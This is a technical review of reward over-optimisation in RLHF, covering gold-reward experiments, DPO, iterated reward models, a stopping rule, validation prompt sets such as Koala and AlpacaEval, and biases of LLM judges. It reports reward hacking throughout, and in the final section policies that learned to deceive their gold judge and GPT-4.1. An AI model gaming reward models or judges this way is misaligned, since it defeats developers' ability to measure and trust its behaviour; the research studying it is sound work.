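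If the result holds, early stopping takes fewer training runs than a penalty. One unpenalised run passes through every distance, so a developer can save checkpoints and choose among them afterwards, whereas each penalty strength needs its own run. However, choosing a checkpoint requires a trustworthy validation measure. A penalty works without monitoring during the run, but it helps only if it makes the run settle before the peak, and finding a strength that does this requires the same kind of measurement. The experiment also did not separately measure side effects, such as lost fluency, that a gold model's score might not reflect.

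Even in the runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on large changes within a round slowed the policy's drift from its starting point.

### Testing against a reward that is actually true

The gold reward is still the output of a language model, and it can score a wrong answer above the right one. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, and that the results might not transfer to real annotators, for instance because reward models tend to resemble one another.

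Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *(N, K)-Puzzle* by choosing a task that a short program can score. The model receives N numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target K. For example, it can reach 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 by writing 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8 and 8 × 3 = 24. A fully correct answer earns 1, an answer in the correct format that misses the target earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.

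They first trained a 124-million-parameter model to play the game by imitation. It solved 43.5 per cent of unseen puzzles of the kinds in its training data and 8.8 per cent of puzzles with new combinations of N and K. They then ran PPO twice, once with the true reward and once with a reward model trained on the imitation model's answers.

When the policy was trained on the true reward, accuracy kept improving on both kinds of puzzle. When it was trained on the reward model, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below where it started. This is good evidence that the reward model caused the decline, rather than PPO or the length of training. Several settings differed between the runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the run with the true reward did not collapse even though it had the higher initial learning rate.

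The reward model had looked good on familiar puzzles before training began. When it picked the best of five answers, it reached 60 per cent accuracy, against 61.9 per cent for a perfect picker. On the new kinds of puzzle, with 20 answers to choose from, it reached 12.7 per cent, while a perfect picker would have reached 26.9 per cent. An ordinary test on familiar prompts would have missed most of this weakness.

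The trained policy favoured wrong answers that were nearly right. In one, the model reached 23 instead of 24, and the reward model gave it 4.2, compared with 6.0 for a correct solution to another puzzle. The gap was too small to stop the policy from settling on near misses that reliably earned a moderate score.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a strong KL penalty stopped the model from learning, while a weak one did not prevent performance from dropping. They replaced it with a rule that penalised any answer containing a token to which the starting model gave a probability below a set threshold. Their listed settings for training against the reward model include this rule, so it apparently did not prevent the later decline. With neither the KL penalty nor this rule, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

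### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It rearranges the exact solution to the RLHF objective to give the reward in terms of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy:

implicit reward = b × log(policy probability / reference probability)

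Here b is the strength of the KL penalty, and the formula omits a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the usual loss for fitting a reward model, then adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. The policy has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that it does not. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which change the shape of the loss. For each they tried seven penalty strengths and saved checkpoints during a single pass through the data. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

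Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model hardly declined when trained with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so these data are better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows that exact formula.

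Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so neither could be used to locate the peak. A developer using DPO therefore needs an outside judge just as much as one using PPO, and should save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this by arguing that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have two answers in the data, with one annotator preferring the first and another preferring the second. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1 per cent and puts the other 98 per cent on an answer that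 no annotator has seen.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Anthropic and Meta both retrained their reward models on fresh comparisons as their projects went on, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Adding the gains from the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

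The extra term, βd log k, is how much more k rounds gain than a single round of the same total length. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds covering a total distance of 4.48 would gain 4.28, while a single round would gain 1.79. If each round ran to its own peak, four rounds would gain exactly four times as much as one. The team expected the formula to break down beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote new answers, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

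Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL under every method tested for combining the preference data. The best method also required the most computation, because it retrained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds together.

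Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, because damage to the policy did not carry over to the next round. When the team continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Blending the latest policy's weights with those it had started from gave steady improvement but did not recover the worst runs. Stopping late is therefore riskier for a developer who carries the policy forward, because the next reward model may not repair the damage.

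The average scores also made the proxies look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards and found that the distributions diverged again at high KL in every round, including rounds where the averages had moved closer together.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

All these experiments found the peak by measuring the true reward or a substitute for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer who knew only the proxy reward and a limit on how wrong it might be could stop training before the true reward began to fall. They studied small problems, such as finding a route across a grid, in which an agent chooses actions to move between a finite number of states.

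Each policy in such a problem has a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of all such lists. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures the proxy's error. When θ = 0, the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

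If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving the policy in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. But action frequencies have limits, since an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. When the policy reaches a limit, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

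The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let φ be the angle between the direction in which the policy is moving and the direction of the proxy. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case the true reward lies a further θ away, at an angle of φ + θ, and it falls if that exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when cos φ < sin θ. So the developer should stop at the first checkpoint for which the next step would give

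gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × maximum rate of gain

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate, and with θ = 10 degrees, when it is rising at less than 17 per cent of it. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary that states the rule has it right.)

The rule guarantees that the true reward will not have fallen by the time training stops, as long as the true reward is within θ of the proxy. If the proxy's rate of gain also declines steadily during training, the chosen checkpoint has the best worst-case true reward of any in the run. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the guarantee still holds.

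Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on a wide range of small problems with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would still have risen.

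The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the proxy's actual error. If the developer sets it too low, the rule can stop too late, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the reward model, or by having experts judge the true reward directly, though the second method requires the trusted scorer that the rule seemed to replace.

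Language models add a practical obstacle, because the states are all the possible beginnings of a text and nobody can list how often a policy visits each one. Using √KL as the distance instead would lose the guarantee and probably give a poor stopping signal. In Gao's simulation, the proxy reward kept rising almost in proportion to √KL long after the gold reward had peaked, so its rate of gain would have given little reason to stop.

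## 2023: the Koala evaluation set and the choice of validation prompts

A developer must choose which prompts the checkpoints will answer before anyone or anything can score the answers. OpenAI could validate InstructGPT on requests from its own customers, and Anthropic could use its crowdworkers' conversations. University groups that began building chatbots in 2023 had no such source of prompts, so they put together public sets. The Koala evaluation set, from the University of California, Berkeley, became part of larger collections that other teams used to compare models.

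### The Koala prompts

Koala is a chatbot that a Berkeley group made by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA on conversations gathered from the web. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Koala*, together with a test set of 180 real queries that users had posted online. They trained the chatbot by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so they designed the prompts to compare finished models, not to choose checkpoints. Hugging Face's *Koala-test-set* is a copy of a file from Gudibande's GitHub account, and its 180 prompts are numbered 0 to 179.

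The prompts vary widely in subject and length. One user wants a time slot on 21 December converted from Pacific time to Taipei time, and another wants a story about nuclear physics in the style of Dr Seuss. Another submits a multiple-choice question about the banking term for using consumer reports to make unrequested firm offers of credit, and one wants to look attentive on a video call while asleep. Some prompts are a few words long, while one contains an entire article on Northern Irish slang with a request for a 500-word version.

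Some of these have a definite answer, such as the Taipei slot, which begins at 5 a.m. the next day. Others cannot be answered from the information given. One prompt states that Navina has $30 a week more than her younger sister and asks how much each of them has. Such a question is useful for validation because a policy that has learned to sound confident may invent two figures.

To limit overlap with Koala's training data, Geng and colleagues removed every query with a BLEU score above 20 per cent against any training example. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Because the filter matches words, it can miss reworded questions. It also covers only Koala's training data, so other developers who use the prompts have to repeat the check on their own. The group also removed non-English and coding prompts because its raters could not reliably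 judge the answers.

About 100 crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Each pair had one answer from the main Koala model and one from ChatGPT, Stanford's Alpaca (another fine-tuned LLaMA), or a version of Koala trained only on answers from other chatbots. The prompts were the Koala set and 180 that the Alpaca group had used.

On the Alpaca prompts, Koala and Alpaca did about equally well. On the Koala prompts, the raters preferred Koala in nearly half the comparisons and rated it at least as good in 70 per cent. Geng and colleagues point out that the Koala prompts resemble Koala's training conversations, just as the Alpaca prompts resemble Alpaca's training data. The gap between the two chatbots thus depended on the choice of prompts. Similarly, a developer who validates a policy only on prompts like those in its training set may misjudge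 how well it will serve users, who may ask for other things.

### A mixture that imitates real traffic

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for research on methods that learn from human feedback. The team had real requests from a public demonstration of Alpaca but could not release them for privacy reasons, so it combined five public test sets into 805 prompts meant to resemble those requests. Of these prompts, 156 came from Koala. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists the same five sources, with the same number of prompts from each, and adds two more sources.

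| Origin of the prompts | AlpacaFarm mixture | Li and colleagues' collection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 188 |
| Koala | 156 | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 | 129 |
| Vicuna | 80 | 80 |
| LIMA | – | 300 |
| The team itself | – | 64 |
| Total | 805 | 1,130 after removing duplicates |

To test the mixture, Dubois and colleagues hand-picked 200 requests from the demonstration, leaving out those that were unsafe, contained personal details or asked about the chatbot itself. They measured the win rates of 11 systems on these requests and on the mixture, using the same language-model judges and the same comparison answers from OpenAI's Davinci003. The two sets of win rates agreed closely, with an r² of 0.97. The team found it important to combine several sources, but the published r² covers the whole mixture, so it does not show how well the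 156 Koala prompts would have done alone.

The r² of 0.97 is good evidence for using the mixture to compare very different systems, whose win rates on it ranged from 11 per cent for LLaMA before any fine-tuning to 79 per cent for GPT-4. Checkpoints from a single run are much closer together. The systems' win rates had a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, and about 3 per cent of the variance is unexplained, so the typical error is 17 × √0.03, or about 3 points. Two neighbouring checkpoints may differ by less than that. The test also doesn't cover unsafe requests, which the team excluded, or long conversations, because all the prompts were single-turn.

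### Validation prompts in two Meta projects

A public test set is no longer a clean test once a team has used it to make decisions. Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they fine-tuned LLaMA on web text, using a language model to write instructions that each text might answer. They sampled 256 development prompts from their collection, excluding any in AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with 805 prompts. The five parts of the collection shared with AlpacaFarm also total 805 prompts, so only the LIMA prompts and the team's own remained. The development set therefore contained no Koala prompts, and the team could still use those for testing.

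*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used validation prompts to stop training early. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them itself, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO. Every 200 steps, the team saved a checkpoint and had Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 validation examples with the previous checkpoint's. The validation needed an outside judge because the policy supplied its own reward. The team used a different judge, GPT-4, for the final tests.

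It is unconfirmed whether the 253 validation examples included Koala prompts. Yuan and colleagues say they drew these and 256 test prompts from various sources, following Li and colleagues. The two sets total 509 prompts, but Li and colleagues' collection has at most 364 outside AlpacaEval. Unless the sets overlap or include prompts from elsewhere, at least 145 must have come from the AlpacaEval parts of the collection. About a fifth of AlpacaEval's prompts come from Koala. If any of the 145 were validation prompts, the team's AlpacaEval score was based partly on prompts it had already used for validation.

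Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If every checkpoint wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with the one before, each step looks like a tie, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate against the starting checkpoint falls to 45 per cent after five steps. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed answer would make the decline easier to see.

The checks were also far apart. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs in batches of 16, so one pass through the data took about 248 steps, and the first check came four-fifths of the way through. Rafailov and colleagues found in their DPO experiments that runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data. A peak that early would have fallen near step 62 here, long before the team saved its first checkpoint.

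Neither the AlpacaFarm team nor the two Meta teams monitored a policy on Koala prompts alone. A good reason to prefer a mixture is that it provides more prompts. The standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 4 points on 156 prompts and 1.8 points on 805.

### One validation pass

With a set of prompts chosen, a developer can run the same procedure at every checkpoint.

1. Before training, the developer generates one answer to each validation prompt from the reference policy and stores it. These answers are the fixed baseline.
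2. At each checkpoint, the policy answers every prompt under the same settings. Dubois and colleagues sampled most of their models at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls randomness) and capped answers at 300 tokens. Changing either setting partway through a run could look like a change in quality.
3. The developer estimates the KL divergence from these answers.
4. The reward model scores the answers, and the developer subtracts its average score for the baseline answers.
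5. A judge compares each answer with the stored one. Judges often favour whichever answer they read first, so Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each test pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.
6. The developer plots the reward gain and the win rate against the KL divergence and looks for the point where the reward keeps rising but the win rate levels off or falls.

When the curves diverge, the fixed prompts can help the developer find out why. The developer can list every prompt on which an earlier checkpoint beat the baseline and the latest one lost, then read both answers. For example, at 8 nats the policy might reply that Navina's budget can't be worked out, and at 20 nats it might give her $80 and her sister $50. If the reward model scores the second reply higher, the developer has found a specific fault in the reward model. Reading a few dozen such prompts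 may show whether most of the decline comes from that fault or from several.

The early part of a run needs the closest attention. In AlpacaFarm, where over-optimisation appeared under both human and simulated preferences, PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. Each step used 512 answers, so 40 steps was about one pass over the 20,000 training prompts. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would have missed the peak.

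Such frequent checks are affordable only with an automatic judge. At the AlpacaFarm team's 2023 prices, comparisons on all 805 prompts cost $242 per model with human judges and about $10 with simulated ones. Evaluating ten checkpoints would have cost $2,420 or about $100, respectively.

### Rufus-Air: half of the pass in a 2026 run

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. The team put RLHF last because they considered a learned reward especially easy to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, and the 75,815 prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harm.

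Every five steps, the team also measured the reward on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The prompts were new to this stage and very unlike those in HH-RLHF, where the preferred answers average 79 tokens. The team scored the answers with the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward.

The held-out curve could therefore reveal overfitting to requests like those in HH-RLHF, but it could not reliably reveal over-optimisation. However, the team penalised long answers and plotted the average length throughout the run to guard against excessive length, a known exploit.

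Claude Sonnet 4, serving as an outside judge, compared the policy's answers to the Arena-Hard v2 prompts from before and after the stage with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on the hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing, so the stage as a whole improved the model by that judge's standards. But two measurements can't show whether the answers were better still at some point before iteration 29, the checkpoint the team released. The policy was already answering the prompts every five steps, so tracking the win rate during training would have required only the extra judging.

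The same prompts were used for monitoring and for the final result, so if the reward curve influenced the choice of iteration 29, the final win rates were measured on prompts already used to select the checkpoint. The change of scorer reduces this problem, because a checkpoint that scored well by chance with the Skywork model may not do so with Claude, but a separate set of prompts would have been safer.

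With any reward model, only changes in score since the start of the run can be compared between the two sets of prompts, because average scores can differ widely between data sets. Chang and colleagues found, for example, that the Skywork model gives the preferred answers an average score of −4.2 in HH-RLHF and 17.1 in a data set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

### What the prompts need

Validation prompts should resemble what users will ask. The Koala prompts came from real users, but only from those who chose to publish their queries. People probably publish their more entertaining exchanges, so the set likely underrepresents dull or private requests. All the AlpacaFarm prompts also lack follow-up questions. This matters because Anthropic had already found that its policies improved less in live conversations than their replies to held-out prompts suggested. A developer with a product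 can do better by sampling its own traffic, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Breadth is just as important, since training can damage abilities that the reward model never tests. When the Rufus-Air team trained on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, coding and instruction following became noticeably worse. The Koala set deliberately leaves out coding prompts, so a developer who validated on it alone could have missed the decline in coding. In the final run, the team also monitored separate tests of instruction following and mathematics, whose scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

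Even on a broad prompt set, a policy can get much worse in one category with little change in its average score. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the AlpacaEval prompts by subject and found that 52, or 6.5 per cent, were on mathematics and logical reasoning. If a policy's win rate on these fell by 20 points, its overall win rate would fall by only 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error. Developers should therefore plot important categories separately and include enough prompts in each.

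The prompts must also be hard enough to separate good answers from bad ones. GPT-4 rated 600 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts at 4 or below on a ten-point scale of complexity, and only 17 at 8 or above. Those ratings are rough, but easy prompts make differences between checkpoints harder to detect. Suppose three-quarters of a set is so easy that every checkpoint ties with the baseline. A fall in win rate from 66 to 50 per cent on the remaining quarter then appears as a fall from 54 to 50 per cent overall.

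### Leakage and saturation

A prompt set becomes less useful for validation once its prompts appear in the training data. The Koala queries were on the web before anyone made a test set of them, and later training collections may also pick them up from public copies of that set. AlpacaFarm's evaluation mixture includes 129 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so a team that trains on HH-RLHF should check for those prompts before validating on the mixture.

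Matching words catches only some of the overlap. For mathematics and knowledge tests, Chang and colleagues searched their supervised training data for every eight-word phrase in each test problem and found 26 contaminated pairs of training samples and test problems. They then used a language model to find training samples close in meaning to the test problems and read the closest matches themselves, which revealed another 42 pairs that the word search had missed. They ran the same checks on their reinforcement learning prompts, but the tests they name do not include Arena-Hard v2.

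A team can overfit to its validation prompts even if they are secret and never enter the training data. If it uses the same prompts to choose its learning rate, reward model and stopping point over dozens of runs, it will gradually select settings that happen to suit those prompts. The remedy is to replace some of the prompts between projects and score a few old checkpoints on the new set, so that the results remain comparable.

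Saturation is a different problem, in which models beat the baseline so often that further changes barely show. On the original AlpacaEval, GPT-4 beat Davinci003's answers 95 per cent of the time in 2023, and Llama 2's largest chat model did so 93 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model shows how much information this costs. If p is the win rate, a small improvement δ in the policy's score raises it by about p(1 − p)δ, while the standard error on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing the first by the second gives

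signal relative to noise = δ√(n × p(1 − p))

The number of prompts needed to detect a given improvement is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). At a win rate of 95 per cent, a developer needs 5.3 times as many prompts as at 50 per cent. At 89 per cent, Rufus-Air's final result on the hard prompts, the factor is about 2.6. The calculation assumes the policy has the same advantage on every prompt, but it explains why a baseline close to the policy's level works best.

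AlpacaEval 2.0 kept the 805 prompts but replaced Davinci003 with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues' last model won only 20 per cent of these comparisons, which left plenty of room for improvement. The questions were no harder, though, so if both models convert the Taipei time correctly, the judge can compare only their style.

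## 2023 onwards: what judges and human raters catch and miss

Since 2023, developers have mostly used automated judges to decide whether checkpoints' answers to the validation prompts have improved. These judges are faster and much cheaper than human raters. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues planned to collect about 20,000 human comparisons over two weeks, but most of their training methods finished in under two hours, so human ratings on that schedule couldn't guide a run in progress.

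### What a judge has to notice

A validation judge is useful only if it disagrees with the reward model on the answers the reward model gets wrong. Its overall rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to whether it does.

Suppose a policy's ordinary answers beat the baseline 60 per cent of the time. During training, a growing share of its answers contain a made-up statistic. The reward model overrates these answers, and people would always reject them. One judge reverses the right verdict on a random 24 per cent of prompts. Another is always right about ordinary answers but accepts 80 per cent of answers with a made-up statistic.

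| Share of answers with a made-up statistic | True win rate | Judge with random errors | Judge fooled by the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| 20% | 48% | 49% | 64% |
| 30% | 42% | 46% | 66% |

At the last checkpoint, both judges agree with people on 76 per cent of prompts. The judge with random errors shows the decline at about half its true size, while the fooled judge shows steady improvement. A developer who compared the two before training would have chosen the wrong one, because the judge that was later fooled made no errors at that point.

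If a judge reverses a random share e of the verdicts, then

measured win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

Random judge errors shrink the measured differences between checkpoints but don't change the checkpoints' order. The developer can compensate by using more prompts, about 3.7 times as many at an error rate of e = 0.24. More prompts don't correct errors that the judge shares with the reward model.

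### AlpacaFarm's three sources of feedback

Dubois and colleagues tested whether simulated feedback would reproduce the over-optimisation that occurs with human feedback. They collected preference labels from crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. The pool combined three OpenAI models with different prompts, including one that told the model to prefer long answers and one that told it to prefer short ones. They also reversed 25 per cent of the pool's training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

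They fitted a reward model to each set of labels and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. They plotted the win rate against the proxy reward as optimisation increased. Each source of labels also judged the resulting answers, but the pool's labels were not reversed for this step.

The team measured each source's variability as the rate at which one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

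| Source of labels and verdicts | Variability | Win rate as the proxy reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.43 for training, 0.26 for judging | Rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No fall |

A developer relying on the single GPT-4 prompt would have thought it safe to optimise for much longer. With that prompt, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO. But human raters preferred PPO's answers to Davinci003's in 55 per cent of comparisons, against 51 per cent for best-of-1,024.

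Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves the policy more errors to exploit. A follow-up test with best-of-n supports this. Win rates kept rising when the 13 annotators supplied labels without added noise, but seemed to decline when the team added noise to labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. The decline was strongest when the team used the 13 annotators and added noise to their labels. Of the noise levels tried (0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent), 25 per cent was the lowest that caused a decline.

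Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the average signal per label. For closely matched answers, 10,000 labels with this error rate carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on fewer comparisons led to lower gold scores.

The plateau in the GPT-4 results could also mean that GPT-4 missed the policy's errors, since it had labelled the training data using the same prompt. Human ratings give some evidence against this for short runs. After 30 PPO steps with GPT-4's labels, the policy won 50 per cent of human comparisons, up from 44 per cent for the starting model. A policy trained for 40 steps on the noisy pool's labels won only 43 per cent. The human ratings don't cover the heavier optimisation at which the GPT-4 evaluation still showed no decline.

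### How often judges agree with people

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65 per cent of pairs. Another person agreed with it on 66 per cent, so by this measure an LLM judge was about as good as one more crowdworker. The paper attributes the 65 per cent to a single GPT-4 prompt in one place and to the whole pool of simulated annotators in another. Its best GPT-4 prompt reached 68 per cent.

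When people often disagree, it is hard to tell when a judge is wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, examined this with Anthropic's preference data, on which crowdworkers and researchers had agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. They fitted ten reward models and sorted the validation pairs by how strongly the models, on average, favoured the annotator's chosen answer. They then had GPT-4 label the same pairs.

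| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Reward models most strongly favoured the annotator's choice | 95.6% |
| Reward models were nearly indifferent | 54.4% |
| Reward models most strongly favoured the other answer | 16.4% |

Where the reward models disagreed most with the annotator, GPT-4 usually agreed with the reward models. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the annotator's labels in these cases were mistakes. When they reversed such labels in the training data, the reward model's validation accuracy improved. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so the gain may partly reflect GPT-4's own preferences. If some of the annotators were right, GPT-4 would miss reward model errors that a validation judge needs to catch.

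Newer judges agree with humans more often, although the figures come from different data. For the current version of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), two of the authors labelled 200 pairs of answers that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had already judged. One agreed with GPT-5-nano on 75.5 per cent of the pairs and the other on 75.0 per cent, and they agreed with each other on 78.0 per cent. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 54 per cent. The win rates were similar, at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent for the annotators and 68.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

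All 200 pairs came from a run that used reward shaping, a change to the reward that kept the win rate rising. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the human check on the run without reward shaping, in which the win rate fell while the proxy reward rose. They found GPT-5-nano reliable on a run that was going well, but the judge that was fooled in the example above was also reliable when training was going well.

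Judges catch severe failures. In another of Fu and colleagues' experiments, PPO without reward shaping roughly doubled the length of the policy's answers in one pass through the training prompts. On AlpacaEval, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's in only 0.4 per cent of comparisons. Slower declines are harder to catch, especially when the answers still look good.

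### Length, position and familiar style

In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and simulated annotators did so 64 per cent of the time. People chose answers containing lists 69 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the simulated annotators. A reward model fitted to either set of labels is likely to learn the same preferences. Average length rose from 278 characters before training to 570 with best-of-16 and about 637 with PPO. (Dubois and colleagues give the last figure in tokens, but they capped answers at 300 tokens.)

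Some of the extra length may be useful. When a user asks for the causes of stress, explaining each cause may be better than only listing them. But a judge that favors longer answers would score them higher whether or not the additions helped.

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The usual method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In its simplest form,

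log-odds of a win = quality term + b × difference in length

The developer estimates the quality term and b from all the comparisons, then sets the difference in length to zero. Suppose a policy wins 60 per cent of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41. If length contributes 0.50, removing it leaves −0.09, or a win rate of 48 per cent. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a fuller version that limits the effect of very large length differences and accounts for the difficulty of each prompt.

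Correcting for answer length can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues compared reward transformations, a policy trained with one of them gave answers 73 per cent longer than the starting model's. Its raw win rate was 53.8 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate was 47.6 per cent. Whether this policy had improved depends on whether its users would value the extra text.

Length control works best when some of the policy's answers are longer than the baseline's and others are shorter. Late in a run, nearly all may be longer, and the regression then has to extrapolate to comparisons between answers of equal length, which hardly occur in the data. Length control also doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for lists or flattery. Developers should therefore plot the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together.

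Position bias is easier to remove. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on a fifth of prompts, regardless of quality. If the baseline always comes first, a policy with a true win rate of 60 per cent will score 48 per cent. Randomising the order, as Dubois and colleagues did, raises the score to 58 per cent on average. Judging every pair in both orders, as Yuan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues did, doubles the number of judgements but removes the chance variation that random ordering introduces.

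Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favoured answers written by the same model that was judging. If a policy has learned from that model's answers, the judge may reward the familiar style. A judge from a different model family reduces this risk, but it may have learned similar preferences.

### Judges under optimisation pressure

A developer can correct for a judge's length or position bias only after recognising it. Several papers from 2026 examine what happens when a policy learns to exploit errors in the judge that nobody had identified.

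*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's gold-reward experiment with LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The team then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 unseen prompts.

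With the judges that scored immediately, the gold score again fell while the training score rose. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose to a very high level on both training and test prompts, so those runs had succeeded by every automatic measure.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing the tasks well. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for Arena-Hard v2. One policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90 per cent of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. The researchers had already seen such answers in preliminary experiments and had added instructions to the gold judge's prompt to guard against them.

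Testing the small judges on fixed answers did not predict these results. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge, yet they led to very different policies. The gold judge was also a poor validator because the reasoning judges had learned from its scores and reasoning, so a policy that exploited them could exploit it too. GPT-4.1 was also exploited despite having taken no part in the training, so choosing an unrelated judge is not a complete defence either.

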